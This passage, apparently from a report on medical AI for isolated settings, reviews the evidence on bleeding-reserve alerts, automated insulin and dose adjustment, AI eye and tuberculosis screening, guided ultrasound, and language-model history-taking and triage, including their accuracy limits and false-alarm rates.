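Nobody knows P_c for a real patient, so the software estimates the reserve from the shape of the pulse wave, which a light sensor on the finger records. Each heartbeat sends out a wave, and the blood vessels reflect part of it. The outgoing and reflected waves both change shape as the body compensates. The software compares these shapes with recordings from about 200 volunteers, so it needs no personal baseline, which is useful to a medic who has never seen the casualty before. Schlotman and colleagues describe one volunteer who had used about 70% of the reserve after losing roughly 1,200 ml of blood, and another who had used about 30% after losing 1,400 ml. Both volunteers'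 standard vital signs had hardly changed.

The display works like a fuel gauge, turning from green to yellow at 60% and to red at 30%. In tests with emergency teams and combat medics, adding the display to the usual vital signs shortened the time to act by more than 40% on average.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In 89 trauma patients, the reserve detected 83% of haemorrhages, while systolic blood pressure detected only 26%. In the pig experiment in *Machine Learning Models for Tracking Blood Loss and Resuscitation*, average blood pressure was better than the reserve at distinguishing bleeding from non-bleeding animals. It scored 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while two versions of the reserve scored 0.78 and 0.86. The software had learned from human pulse waves, which may explain part of the difference.

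Bedolla and colleagues compared a version cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the Army's own uncleared version in 20 volunteers. The average difference was close to zero, but individual readings could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. A reading of 45% (yellow) on one device could be 25% (red) or 65% (green) on the other. Readings on both devices fell markedly about 18 to 21 minutes before the test ended. Since every volunteer underwent increasing suction, the experiment can't show how often the devices would raise an alarm in a healthy person going about the day.

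### How many alerts are real

False alarms are likely because other things besides bleeding lower the reserve. In an experiment that Schlotman and colleagues describe, men with a body temperature of 38.2 °C had an average reserve of 43% before any suction, compared with 92% at normal temperature. The reserve also often falls into the red zone when someone stops exercising hard, and astronauts exercise almost every day.

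How much this matters depends on how rare the event is. Let

- p be the share of checks in which the person is really bleeding,
- s be the sensitivity, meaning the share of bleeding people who trigger an alert, and
- c be the specificity, meaning the share of everyone else who do not.

The share of alerts that are real is then

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

The table is only an illustration, because its bleeding rates are invented and its sensitivity and specificity come from different groups. The sensitivity of 83% comes from the trauma patients, and the specificity of 76% comes from 20 healthy volunteers from whom researchers drew blood.

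| Situation, per 10,000 checks | People bleeding | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check, no injury | 10 | 8 | 2,398 | 0.3% |
| After a minor blow | 200 | 166 | 2,352 | 7% |
| After a serious injury | 2,500 | 2,075 | 1,800 | 54% |
| Routine check, specificity raised to 99.9% | 10 | 8 | 10 | 45% |

With hourly checks, a healthy crew of four would get about 23 false alerts a day and would soon start ignoring them. Even if the errors were independent, waiting for two alerts in a row would raise the share of real alerts in routine checks only from 0.3% to 1.2%, and a fever would probably cause both alerts anyway. The gauge is better used after an injury, when bleeding is plausible. Even then, 425 bleeding patients in the third row trigger no alert, so a green display does not rule out bleeding.

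The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the alert leads to. Many kidney stone alerts can be false if they only make someone drink another glass of water, but an alert that leads to a transfusion has to be right much more often.

### Automated insulin delivery

In closed-loop control, a device measures the patient, adjusts the dose and measures again, without a person approving each change. Researchers have tried using it to give fluids to bleeding patients, but the best-established example is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin.

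A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose about every five minutes and sends the value to a small insulin pump. The controller predicts where glucose is heading from these readings, the insulin still active from earlier doses, the patient's settings and, in most systems, the carbohydrate the patient enters before a meal. It gives more insulin if the prediction is too high and reduces or stops the flow if the prediction is too low.

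The controller must account for insulin still active from earlier doses. In a simplified example, a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40. The correction is 60/40 = 1.5 units. If one unit from an earlier dose is still active, the controller should give only another 0.5. Without that subtraction, it would repeat the correction every few minutes until the patient's glucose fell dangerously low. Designers also cap how much insulin the pump can deliver in a given time.

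These systems can fail in several ways, and the pump cannot take back insulin it has already given.

- **Sensor error.** If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin. If it reads too low, perhaps because the patient is lying on it, the pump may stop when the patient needs insulin.
- **Blocked tubing.** The pump records insulin that never reached the patient. Because pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.
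- **Unannounced meals.** Glucose rises faster than the insulin can act, and the extra insulin may cause a low some hours later.

The main American trial of such a system, the International Diabetes Closed-Loop trial, was published in 2019 and followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. Those using the automated system increased their share of time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the control group, who used a sensor and a pump without this automation, stayed at 59%. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis. A 2021 analysis of about 9,000 users found a similar improvement after a year, but it included only people who had kept using the system. Clinicians choose the settings for these devices but do not approve individual doses.

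Newer systems try to work without meal entries. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which six adults used a fully automated system for a week while researchers monitored their safety remotely. Their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time without meal entries and 70.5% with a simplified entry that did not require counting carbohydrates. The controller needs only 11 kilobytes of storage, so it could probably run inside a pump with no outside connection, which would suit a ship or a remote clinic. A one-week pilot with six people is far too small to show how often the system fails.

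### Adjusting doses over weeks and months

Most long-term drugs need changes over weeks, and a person usually takes or injects each dose. Clinicians have delegated some of this work to patients without any AI. In the trial described in *A Self-Management Approach to Managing Hypertension Associated with CKD*, patients with kidney disease agreed on a plan with a physician, close to a standing order, for stepping up their blood pressure drugs. They measured their pressure at home for one week each month and were to contact the research team for the next step if enough readings were high in two consecutive months. In an earlier trial, TASMIN-SR, self-adjustment lowered systolic pressure more than usual care did, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension*.

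Nayak and colleagues had software carry out a similar plan. Their trial, which ran from 2021 to 2022, included 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust once-daily insulin. For the half who used the software, a clinician first approved a starting dose, a target glucose range and the rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient reported recent glucose readings and insulin use to a smart speaker in a conversation of about two minutes, and the speaker stated the next dose. Clinicians did not approve individual changes, but they could see the data and revise the rules, which they did for four of the 16 patients.

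Within eight weeks, 81% of the patients with the speaker reached good glucose control, compared with 25% of those in usual care. The software changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, while clinicians made an average of 1.6 changes in the usual-care group. The software probably did well because it adjusted doses often, since its rules came from published guidelines and the AI only handled the conversation. A nurse who phoned every day might have achieved the same. The speaker group had 11 episodes of mildly low glucose and the usual-care group had 10, and neither had a severe one. But with only 16 patients in the speaker group, the true risk of a severe episode over eight weeks could still be as high as about 17%.

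In hospital, where clinicians approved each change, the gains were smaller. Rodrigues and colleagues report a Chinese trial in which software recommended insulin doses over five days. Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time with their glucose in range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses came from senior endocrinologists alone, so the software was not worse than the specialists. Physicians accepted 98.9% of its recommendations. They may have had little to correct, or they may have stopped checking closely. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the 1.1% they did not accept included the dangerous ones.

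The evidence for blood pressure is weaker. *Artificial intelligence-assisted personalised dose titration for hypertension* (2026), presented at a cardiology congress that August, describes a pilot trial of CURATE.AI, a program that suggests doses to physicians, who make the decision. The trial aimed to recruit only 45 people in three groups, enough to test whether a larger trial is feasible but not whether the program lowers blood pressure.

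Other programs coach patients on diet, sleep and exercise without changing their drugs, so no clinician approves the advice. HealthDay's *AI Based Health Coaching Aids Blood Pressure Management* (2024) reports that blood pressure fell by 5.6/3.8 mmHg after 12 weeks of automated coaching in a 2024 trial with no control group. An earlier randomised trial of 333 people compared a different AI coach with an app that only tracked readings. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* reports that after six months, blood pressure was only 2.0 mmHg lower in the coached group, with a confidence interval from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. Some of the fall in the 2024 trial may therefore have come from regular measurement, or from the tendency of unusually high readings to drift back towards normal.

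### The American programme for heart patients

The most ambitious attempt to remove the clinician's approval comes from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) calls for an AI agent that can change existing prescriptions for conditions such as heart failure and high blood pressure by itself. This goes further than pilots in Utah, where software already renews unchanged prescriptions. A second agent would supervise the first and either let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could also switch it to a safe mode.

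ARPA-H chose six teams in September 2026. It has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, and the teams building the patient-facing agent must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months, according to the agency. Randomised comparisons with usual care come only in the last phase, so there are no results in patients yet.

The solicitation's target for serious errors is under 5% in the first year and under 3% in the second. If 3% applied to each decision, a patient with ten dose changes would have about a 26% chance of at least one serious error, unless the supervisory agent or a clinician caught it. Heart failure is a demanding test because patients need four classes of drugs in gradually rising doses. Atman Health (2026), one of the chosen companies, warns that one wrong adjustment can cause kidney injury, high potassium or an irregular heartbeat. Its language model talks to patients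 and interprets records, while separate, explicit rules determine treatment. A reviewer can trace why the dose changed, but the rules will still give a wrong dose if the language model misinterprets what the patient says.

### What isolation changes

ARPA-H's agents are for patients who can reach a pharmacy, a laboratory and, when necessary, a clinician. In an isolated place, the software needs a record of the medical supplies on hand. Doubling a daily dose makes a 180-day supply last 90 days, so a change that is right for this month may leave the patient untreated later. In Russell and colleagues' hypothetical chest injury case, the software takes future needs into account before recommending a painkiller, and it advises against repeating a blood test because that would use up supplies.

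Drugs that weaken with age can cause dosing errors. If blood pressure tablets have lost a fifth of their strength, the patient's blood pressure rises and the software raises the dose. The higher dose is correct for those tablets, but the same number from a fresher pack would be an overdose. The crew should record which pack each dose came from, and the software should treat a new pack as a possible change of dose.

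A missing laboratory test can rule out a treatment step. For heart failure, Atman Health says that each dose increase must be checked against kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure. A rural clinic with only a blood pressure cuff cannot do the laboratory checks. The software should then keep the current dose or choose a step that is safe without the missing results, and request that a sample go to the district laboratory with the next vehicle.

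Glucose sensors also run out. Each lasts about two weeks, so one patient would need around 57 on a 26-month mission, plus spares, and they expire in storage. Before the last one fails, the patient needs a plan for switching to finger-prick tests and a simpler insulin schedule, and has to practise both while the automated system still works.

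## Examining patients with cameras, X-rays and ultrasound

The sensors used in long-term care take readings with little help, but examining a patient with a camera, an X-ray machine or an ultrasound probe takes more skill, because someone has to obtain a usable image and someone has to interpret it. Software can do either task without the other. An automated eye camera needs little manual alignment, and a chest X-ray mainly requires the patient to stand still in the right place, so developers have concentrated on interpreting these images. Much of the work on ultrasound is about obtaining the image, because it changes with every small movement of the operator's hand.

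### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best before symptoms appear, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States keep to the recommended schedule. The trial led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

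A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One program checks within seconds whether the pictures show the right part of the retina and are sharp and bright enough. If not, the staff member retakes them, and after repeated failures the program recommends drops to widen the pupils. A second program searches the accepted photographs for small bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines what it finds into a single result. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the others come back in a year.

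The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care clinics, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Certified photographers also took wider images of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre graded for comparison. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software flagged 173 of them (87%), including all 16 with the most advanced form, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. An almost identical version had detected 97% in a laboratory test, where the graders had only the photographs given to the software. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the company did not own the reading centre.

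Checking the quality of the photographs matters as much as the diagnosis. Only 65% of participants got usable photographs at the first attempt, and 24% needed the drops. The software never obtained a usable set for 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic should therefore refer any patient whose photographs are unusable.

Recent results from remote communities are encouraging but uneven. *Implementation of A New, Mobile Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Model Incorporating Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2024, a research officer with no health qualification drove a van with an eye camera to nine communities in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Patients got their results on the spot, though 8.4% of the photographs were unusable. The van screened 11 times as many people as the local clinics' cameras had in the same months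 of 2023. Much of that increase probably came from the van itself, calls to overdue patients and free reading glasses.

*A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) tested three programs on photographs of 94 people from the same region, 70% of them First Nations Australians. Google's ARDA detected all 39 images with disease that needed a referral and correctly cleared 95% of the healthy ones. RetCAD detected 97% and cleared 97%. SELENA+ detected 92%, cleared 81%, and rejected almost 13% of all images as unusable, although ophthalmologists could grade more than half of those. Its developers had trained it on photographs from Singapore, which may explain its weaker results. The sample included only 23 people with disease, so ARDA's true detection rate could be as low as 91%. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening*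 (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger Australian trial, found that another system detected 83.7% of cases among 863 people and could not grade 13.4%.

The Pilbara service had a remote clinician on call throughout and sent its photographs to an online platform for grading, so internet failures delayed results. Grading software can also run offline. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that offline software detected 96.9% of cases in clinics that included three Aboriginal Medical Services.

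Many patients screened for diabetic eye disease go home while a specialist reviews their photographs and don't come back. That is a reason to act at once, even though the disease usually takes months or years to cause blindness and the rule for acting or waiting would seem to favour sending the photographs to a specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Rwandan trial in which 275 patients who needed a referral either heard so from the software at once or waited for a human grader. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% went to the referral clinic, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

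### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening has a similar shortage of readers. WHO (2021) recommended that programmes may use software in place of human readers to screen X-rays of people aged 15 and older for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that the expert panel behind the original recommendation compared three programs with human readers and found that their ranges of accuracy overlapped substantially. The panel also noted that in many clinics the human reader is a general practitioner with no radiology training, so the software may compare better in practice than it did in the studies. The recommendation is limited to tuberculosis of the lungs and to digital X-rays taken from the front or back.

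The software gives each X-ray an abnormality score but does not diagnose tuberculosis. People who score above a threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test. The site chooses the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but means testing more healthy people.

To choose a threshold well, a site can X-ray a sample of local people, test everyone's sputum whatever their score, and work out how many cases each possible threshold would catch or miss. The sample must be large. When planning a South African study, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) used WHO's calibration toolkit and calculated that they needed at least 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without (*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*). Where 1% of people have the disease, finding 138 cases means testing about 13,800 people. No remote clinic can do that, so it will have to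 borrow a threshold from a similar population and watch its own test results for signs that the threshold does not fit.

Finding a similar population is difficult, because accuracy varies widely between groups.

| People screened | Threshold | Share of cases detected | Share of others cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, Uganda | 0.5 out of 1 | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| General public, Uganda | 0.1 out of 1 | 89.9% | 83.6% |
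| Communities with much HIV, South Africa | 5 out of 100 | 90% | 44.9% |
| Patients with advanced HIV, Mozambique | 0.5 out of 1 | 50% | 92% |

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports the Ugandan figures, which come from screening 52,835 people at health centres, markets and transport hubs. The researchers did not test the sputum of anyone who scored below 0.1, and assumed that 0.1% of that group had tuberculosis. If the true share was 0.3%, the software detected only 65.6% of cases at a threshold of 0.5. The results differ from South Africa's partly because the people counted as healthy in the South African study had already screened positive for symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray. This made it harder to rule out tuberculosis in them than in passers-by at a Ugandan market.

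HIV is another cause because, in its advanced stage, it changes how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, with fewer of the cavities that make the disease easy to recognise, according to *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*. The most worrying results come from Mozambique. In *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, the software scored 170 patients below the national threshold, and 58 of them had tuberculosis. A clinic with many patients who have advanced HIV cannot rely on a low score to send anyone home.

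The meaning of a score also depends on the patient's age and sex. Sung and colleagues estimated that a man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had a 2% chance of a positive sputum test, whereas a woman of 40 or older had the same chance at 0.89. Older people more often have lung scars from other causes, and men in Uganda have tuberculosis more often than women. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised detection only from 75.0% to 76.9%, but at no cost to the clinic.

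### A worked example for a remote clinic

Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 villagers, of whom 1% have tuberculosis, and the software performs as it did in Uganda. At a threshold of 0.5, it detects about 8 of the 10 cases (0.791 × 10) and wrongly flags about 51 of the other 990 people (0.052 × 990). Only 13% of the people it flags have tuberculosis (7.9/(7.9 + 51.5)). The table repeats the calculation for the lower threshold, and for patients who come to the clinic with a cough, 15% of whom have tuberculosis in this example.

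| Per 1,000 people | Cases detected | Cases missed | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers, threshold 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 51 | 13% |
| Villagers, threshold 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 162 | 5% |
| Patients with a cough, threshold 0.5 | 119 | 31 | 44 | 73% |
| Patients with a cough, threshold 0.1 | 135 | 15 | 139 | 49% |

As with the bleeding alerts, most flags are false where the disease is rare. The software misses far more ill people in the waiting room because more people there are ill. The last two rows are rough estimates, since the software's accuracy would probably differ in people with symptoms.

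The best threshold for the village depends on how many tests the clinic has and how many people it can screen. Suppose it has 100 sputum tests until the next delivery. At a threshold of 0.5, those tests are enough to screen about 1,680 people and find about 13 cases, while at 0.1 they run out after about 580 people and 5 cases. If thousands of people live within reach, the clinic should use the higher threshold. If only 500 do, it has enough tests for the lower one, which would use about 86 and find an average of 4.5 of the 5 cases, compared with 4 at the higher threshold.

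### Guiding a novice's probe

Ultrasound is the most useful imaging method for isolated places, because the machine is small, runs on a battery and emits no radiation. But the probe is hard to handle. A tilt of a few degrees can turn a clear view of the heart into a grey blur, and a beginner often can't tell which way to tilt it back. On the space station, a specialist on the ground watches the picture and tells the astronaut how to move the probe. Near Mars, a crew that sent a useless scan to Earth would wait up to 44 minutes to find out, then have to start again. Software that rejects a useless scan immediately avoids that delay, even if a surgeon on Earth still interprets the images.

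Guidance software for heart ultrasound is trained on images that experts recorded at many probe positions. It compares the live image with the standard view, estimates how far the probe is from the right position, and displays an instruction, such as "slide towards the breastbone" or "turn clockwise". A meter on the screen rises as the view improves. The software records a clip automatically when the view is good enough, and can save the best attempt if the operator never gets a good enough view.

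Narang and colleagues tested this approach in 2021 with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. Each nurse scanned 30 hospital patients, and trained sonographers scanned the same 240 people without the software. Cardiologists who did not know who had made each scan judged 98.8% of the nurses' scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left side of the heart and to look for fluid around the heart. They judged 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right side. Baloescu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the lungs of 176 patients with shortness of breath. Of the scans that health workers made with the software's guidance, 98.3% were good enough for a diagnosis, and ultrasound experts without the software did no better.

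Both trials measured whether an expert could use the images. They did not test whether the software or the operator could make a diagnosis, or whether patients did better. Neither trial included novices working without guidance, so it is unknown how much of the success was due to the software.

In pregnancy, the operator can move the probe across the abdomen in fixed lines without looking for any particular view, and software estimates the age of the pregnancy from the whole recording. Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested this with 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina whose pregnancies had been dated by an early scan. Novices with a cheap battery-powered probe were off by an average of 3.2 days, and professional sonographers with full-size machines by 3.0 days. Because the software did both tasks, this is the closest of the three to something a clinic could use with no outside contact.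 A midwife can act on the estimate directly, for example when deciding whether labour has started too early.

### Ultrasound on the space station

Novices can perform some medical scans without AI by following NASA's Autonomous Medical Officer Support (AMOS), a set of instructions in text, photographs and video that runs in a web browser on the space station's computers. *Autonomous Medical Officer Support (AMOS) Software Technology Demonstrations* describes three demonstrations in which one astronaut scanned another's bladder and kidneys. None of the astronauts had trained for these scans before the flight, and they had no contact with the ground during them. The operators studied for about 40 minutes the day before.

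A sonographer on Earth later scored the images from 0 to 3, with 2 as the minimum for clinical use. The analysis left out one pair of astronauts who had not followed the instructions for the initial review. The others obtained at least one adequate image of every view, with one exception. One crew scanned the right kidney again at the end of the session and, in seven minutes, did noticeably better than on the first attempt.

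The exception occurred because the operator mistakenly closed the examination after scanning the full bladder, which returned the machine to its default settings. The next scans took longer and looked worse. Another operator accidentally pressed a button that flipped the image from left to right. AMOS could not detect either error because it has no access to the image, and image-reading software should help most with errors like these. Speed is another limitation. The crew that repeated the scan spent a total of 73 minutes on the kidneys, which is acceptable for a suspected stone but far too long for a chest injury.

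AMOS also leaves the interpretation to someone else, and all the volunteers were healthy. The demonstrations therefore show that astronauts can capture images of a kidney, but they don't show whether astronauts can find a kidney stone. Separately, a group at NASA's Ames research centre is training models to analyse images of organs, according to NASA's *Medics*. Digital Watch's *Astronauts test AI-assisted health checks in orbit* reports that astronauts on the station have also tested EchoFinder-2, which uses augmented reality to show where to put the probe and AI to analyse the scan.

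NASA has since connected a handheld ultrasound probe, the Butterfly iQ3, to its prototype digital assistant for crew medical officers. *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, by Ejenta, a company that worked on the project, describes a demonstration at Johnson Space Center in which the system guided a stand-in medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain, including a scan for a kidney stone. In a conference abstract from May 2026, NASA calls the integration successful and credits it with "real-time diagnostic functionality". The abstract is evidence of little more than that the parts work together, because it omits accuracy figures, the number of people scanned and how often the guidance failed.

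### Why these tasks came early, and where the software fails

Eye photographs and chest X-rays suited early automation because the software needs only one kind of image to answer one question, whereas a doctor taking a history has to decide what to ask next. Researchers can also check the software's answer against firmer evidence than another opinion, such as a sputum test or an expert reading of better photographs. When an image is too poor to use, the software can often detect this and give no answer, which researchers call abstention.

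A new device can make a diagnostic program less reliable without setting off the quality check. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera may be sharp but still differ in colour, contrast or field of view from the images the program learned from. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight American clinics, which the makers of the first authorised eye system ran when they paired it with a cheaper handheld camera. That camera takes one lower-contrast picture per eye and covers less of the retina. Remote services can't always wait for such a study. The main camera in the Pilbara van broke down after a trip on rough roads, and a handheld backup took 111 of the 155 photographs that Li and colleagues analysed. A planner should ask for test results from the backup camera as well as the main one.

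Quality checks can also fail outside the clinic by rejecting too many images. In Thailand, an eye screening system rejected between 8% and 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. If every rejection means a day's travel to a specialist, a programme that rejects close to 39% of images may be worse for patients than a less accurate one that accepts more.

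In weightlessness, fluid moves towards the head and organs shift. On Earth, a clinician looks for internal bleeding where blood would pool and for a collapsed lung where air would rise, but blood and air do not settle in the same way in orbit. Software trained on patients lying in hospital beds could check the wrong place and report nothing abnormal. Researchers have made a "space-normal" atlas from about 20,000 ultrasound images taken on the station, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The images come from expeditions with crews of two, so they probably show only about ten people, and they show healthy organs. Very few scans of sick astronauts are available for training or testing software.

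Software can miss diseases it was not trained to find, and these failures are the hardest to notice. In the American eye trial, 37 participants had signs of other eye conditions, such as an enlarged optic cup, which can indicate glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software flagged 18 of them for diabetic disease, and the other 19 would have gone home without a referral. Similarly, tuberculosis software may give a low score to a patient with lung cancer. Long spaceflights can make the optic nerve swell. This swelling shows in the same kind of photograph as diabetic damage, but a diabetic screening program has no output for it.

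A human reader might have noticed any of these. A clinic can partly make up for this by having the software report "no sign of tuberculosis" instead of "normal", and by keeping the images for a clinician to review when the connection returns. A patient with a cough and a low score still needs someone to find the cause.

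## Taking a history, diagnosing and judging urgency

Finding the cause of a cough requires asking how long it has lasted, whether the patient has lost weight and who else at home is ill. Large language models can hold that conversation, so they could in principle take a patient from the first complaint to a treatment plan. They are harder to test than an AI that reads X-rays because a mistake early in the conversation affects every later step and the information comes from a person who may leave out something important.

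### The steps of a consultation

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system from Google, is a typical example. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that 100 patients of a Boston clinic used by text chat before an urgent appointment. AMIE first asks about the main complaint. It then keeps updating a summary of the patient, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan, and uses these to choose the next question. Before it gives an assessment, it repeats the summary so that the patient can correct it.

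The typical failure in taking a history is leaving something out. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares primary care doctors with a system called AI co-clinician, in 30 telehealth consultations each. The system came fairly close to the doctors in listing possible diagnoses (73% against 84%). One of its largest shortfalls was in asking about past illnesses and about parts of the body the patient had not mentioned. On a spacecraft, the medical record could supply the past illnesses, but it won't include a new symptom that the patient considers irrelevant and doesn't mention.

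Missing information from the patient seems to affect treatment more than diagnosis. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) used 254 invented cases to compare a system that exchanged about 12 questions and answers per case with GPT-5, which had only a basic prompt and usually answered straight after the first message. The system that asked questions got the diagnosis right in 91% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-5, and the treatment right in 54%, compared with 38%. This may be because treatment depends on details such as allergies and other drugs the patient takes, though the two systems probably differed in more than the number of questions.

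A good next question is one whose answer could change what the crew does. Suppose a crew member has pain in the side, and the software puts the chance of an infected, blocked kidney at 10% and of a simple kidney stone at 90%. Suppose also that 80% of patients with the infection have a fever, but only 5% of those with a simple stone do. By the same formula used for real alerts, a fever on the thermometer raises the chance of infection to 64% (0.08/(0.08 + 0.045)), and a normal temperature lowers it to about 2%. Asking whether the pain comes in waves would leave the chance at 10% if both groups answered yes equally often. This invented example shows why a one-minute measurement can be more useful than ten further questions. It also shows why it is dangerous for a caregiver to report "no fever" after only feeling the patient's forehead.

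Software can also fail by ordering tests while the patient gets worse. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, tested for this in a training simulator where the virtual patient's condition changes while results are pending. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled four cases: low blood sugar, pneumonia, stroke and heart failure. It completed at least as many cases as medical students did and ordered the most informative tests first. It talked to the patient less than either the students or an emergency physician did. Completing a case in the simulator requires little conversation, but talking to a real patient may be the only way to get the history. Someone on a ship would also have to draw the blood for a test that takes one click in the simulator.

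When the software ranks diagnoses, the right one is often on the list but not at the top. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 90% of the patients, but its first choice matched for only 56%. A doctor can use the whole list to plan tests, but a crew member who simply treats the first condition listed will often treat the wrong one.

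The plan that follows a diagnosis may be sensible but impossible to carry out. Reviewers who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. An impractical plan might mean an unnecessary appointment in Boston, but on a ship in mid-ocean it might require a scan or a drug that isn't on board.

### Judging urgency

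Triage, or sorting patients by urgency, needs less detail than diagnosis, since a caregiver can recognise an emergency without knowing its cause. Its most dangerous error is undertriage, or rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is.

Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two triage programs on 10,030 cases and reports that undertriage was concentrated among level 1 patients. The first program rated 45.1% of them at level 3, 4 or 5. Almost all of the second program's errors in this group were off by one level. In one simulated case of suspected meningitis, the second program named the disease in all 20 repeated runs but chose level 2 every time, although the record gave level 1. In a hospital, that patient would probably still see a doctor soon, but an isolated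 crew that waits for Earth's advice on level 2 cases could lose 44 minutes.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers there carried out the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 conversations. According to the summary in *CARE-Bench* (2026), the tool undertriaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and overtriaged 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke. In other cases, Digital Health Insights reports, it identified a dangerous finding in its explanation but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

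Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the emergency figure comes from only 64 answers to variants of four cases, which cover just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. They also criticise the format. The instructions banned clarifying questions and required an answer of one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), where C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

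Their first experiment, on cases that language models generated under a doctor's direction, supported this criticism. For one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Their second experiment tested six models, not including ChatGPT Health, on the original 60 cases. There, the models did worst when they could answer freely.

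| Format | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Undertriage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Every free answer that counted as undertriage in the four emergencies told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no letter for that, so the scorers recorded it as C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the measured failure depends on the format and the scoring. That is a fair criticism of the 51.6% figure, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe. Ketoacidosis can become dangerous within hours, so seeing a doctor the same day may be too late. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient had to check or report. Only a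 test with several exchanges can show whether the software responds correctly to the patient's reply.

The original four options are of little use at an isolated site, since there may be no emergency department to go to. Planners could replace them with categories based on the local delay, such as "treat now", "stabilise and ask" and "can wait for a reply". They should also tell caregivers that if an answer's explanation and recommendation disagree, they should act on the more serious of the two.

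The software's stated confidence does not reliably warn of these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in every one. *ELICITED* (2026) tests models in conversations based on hospital records. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, reported lower confidence when they rated a very urgent patient as level 4 or 5, but other models did not. A confidence threshold that works with one model may therefore fail after an upgrade or a switch to a smaller model that can run offline.

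### NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant

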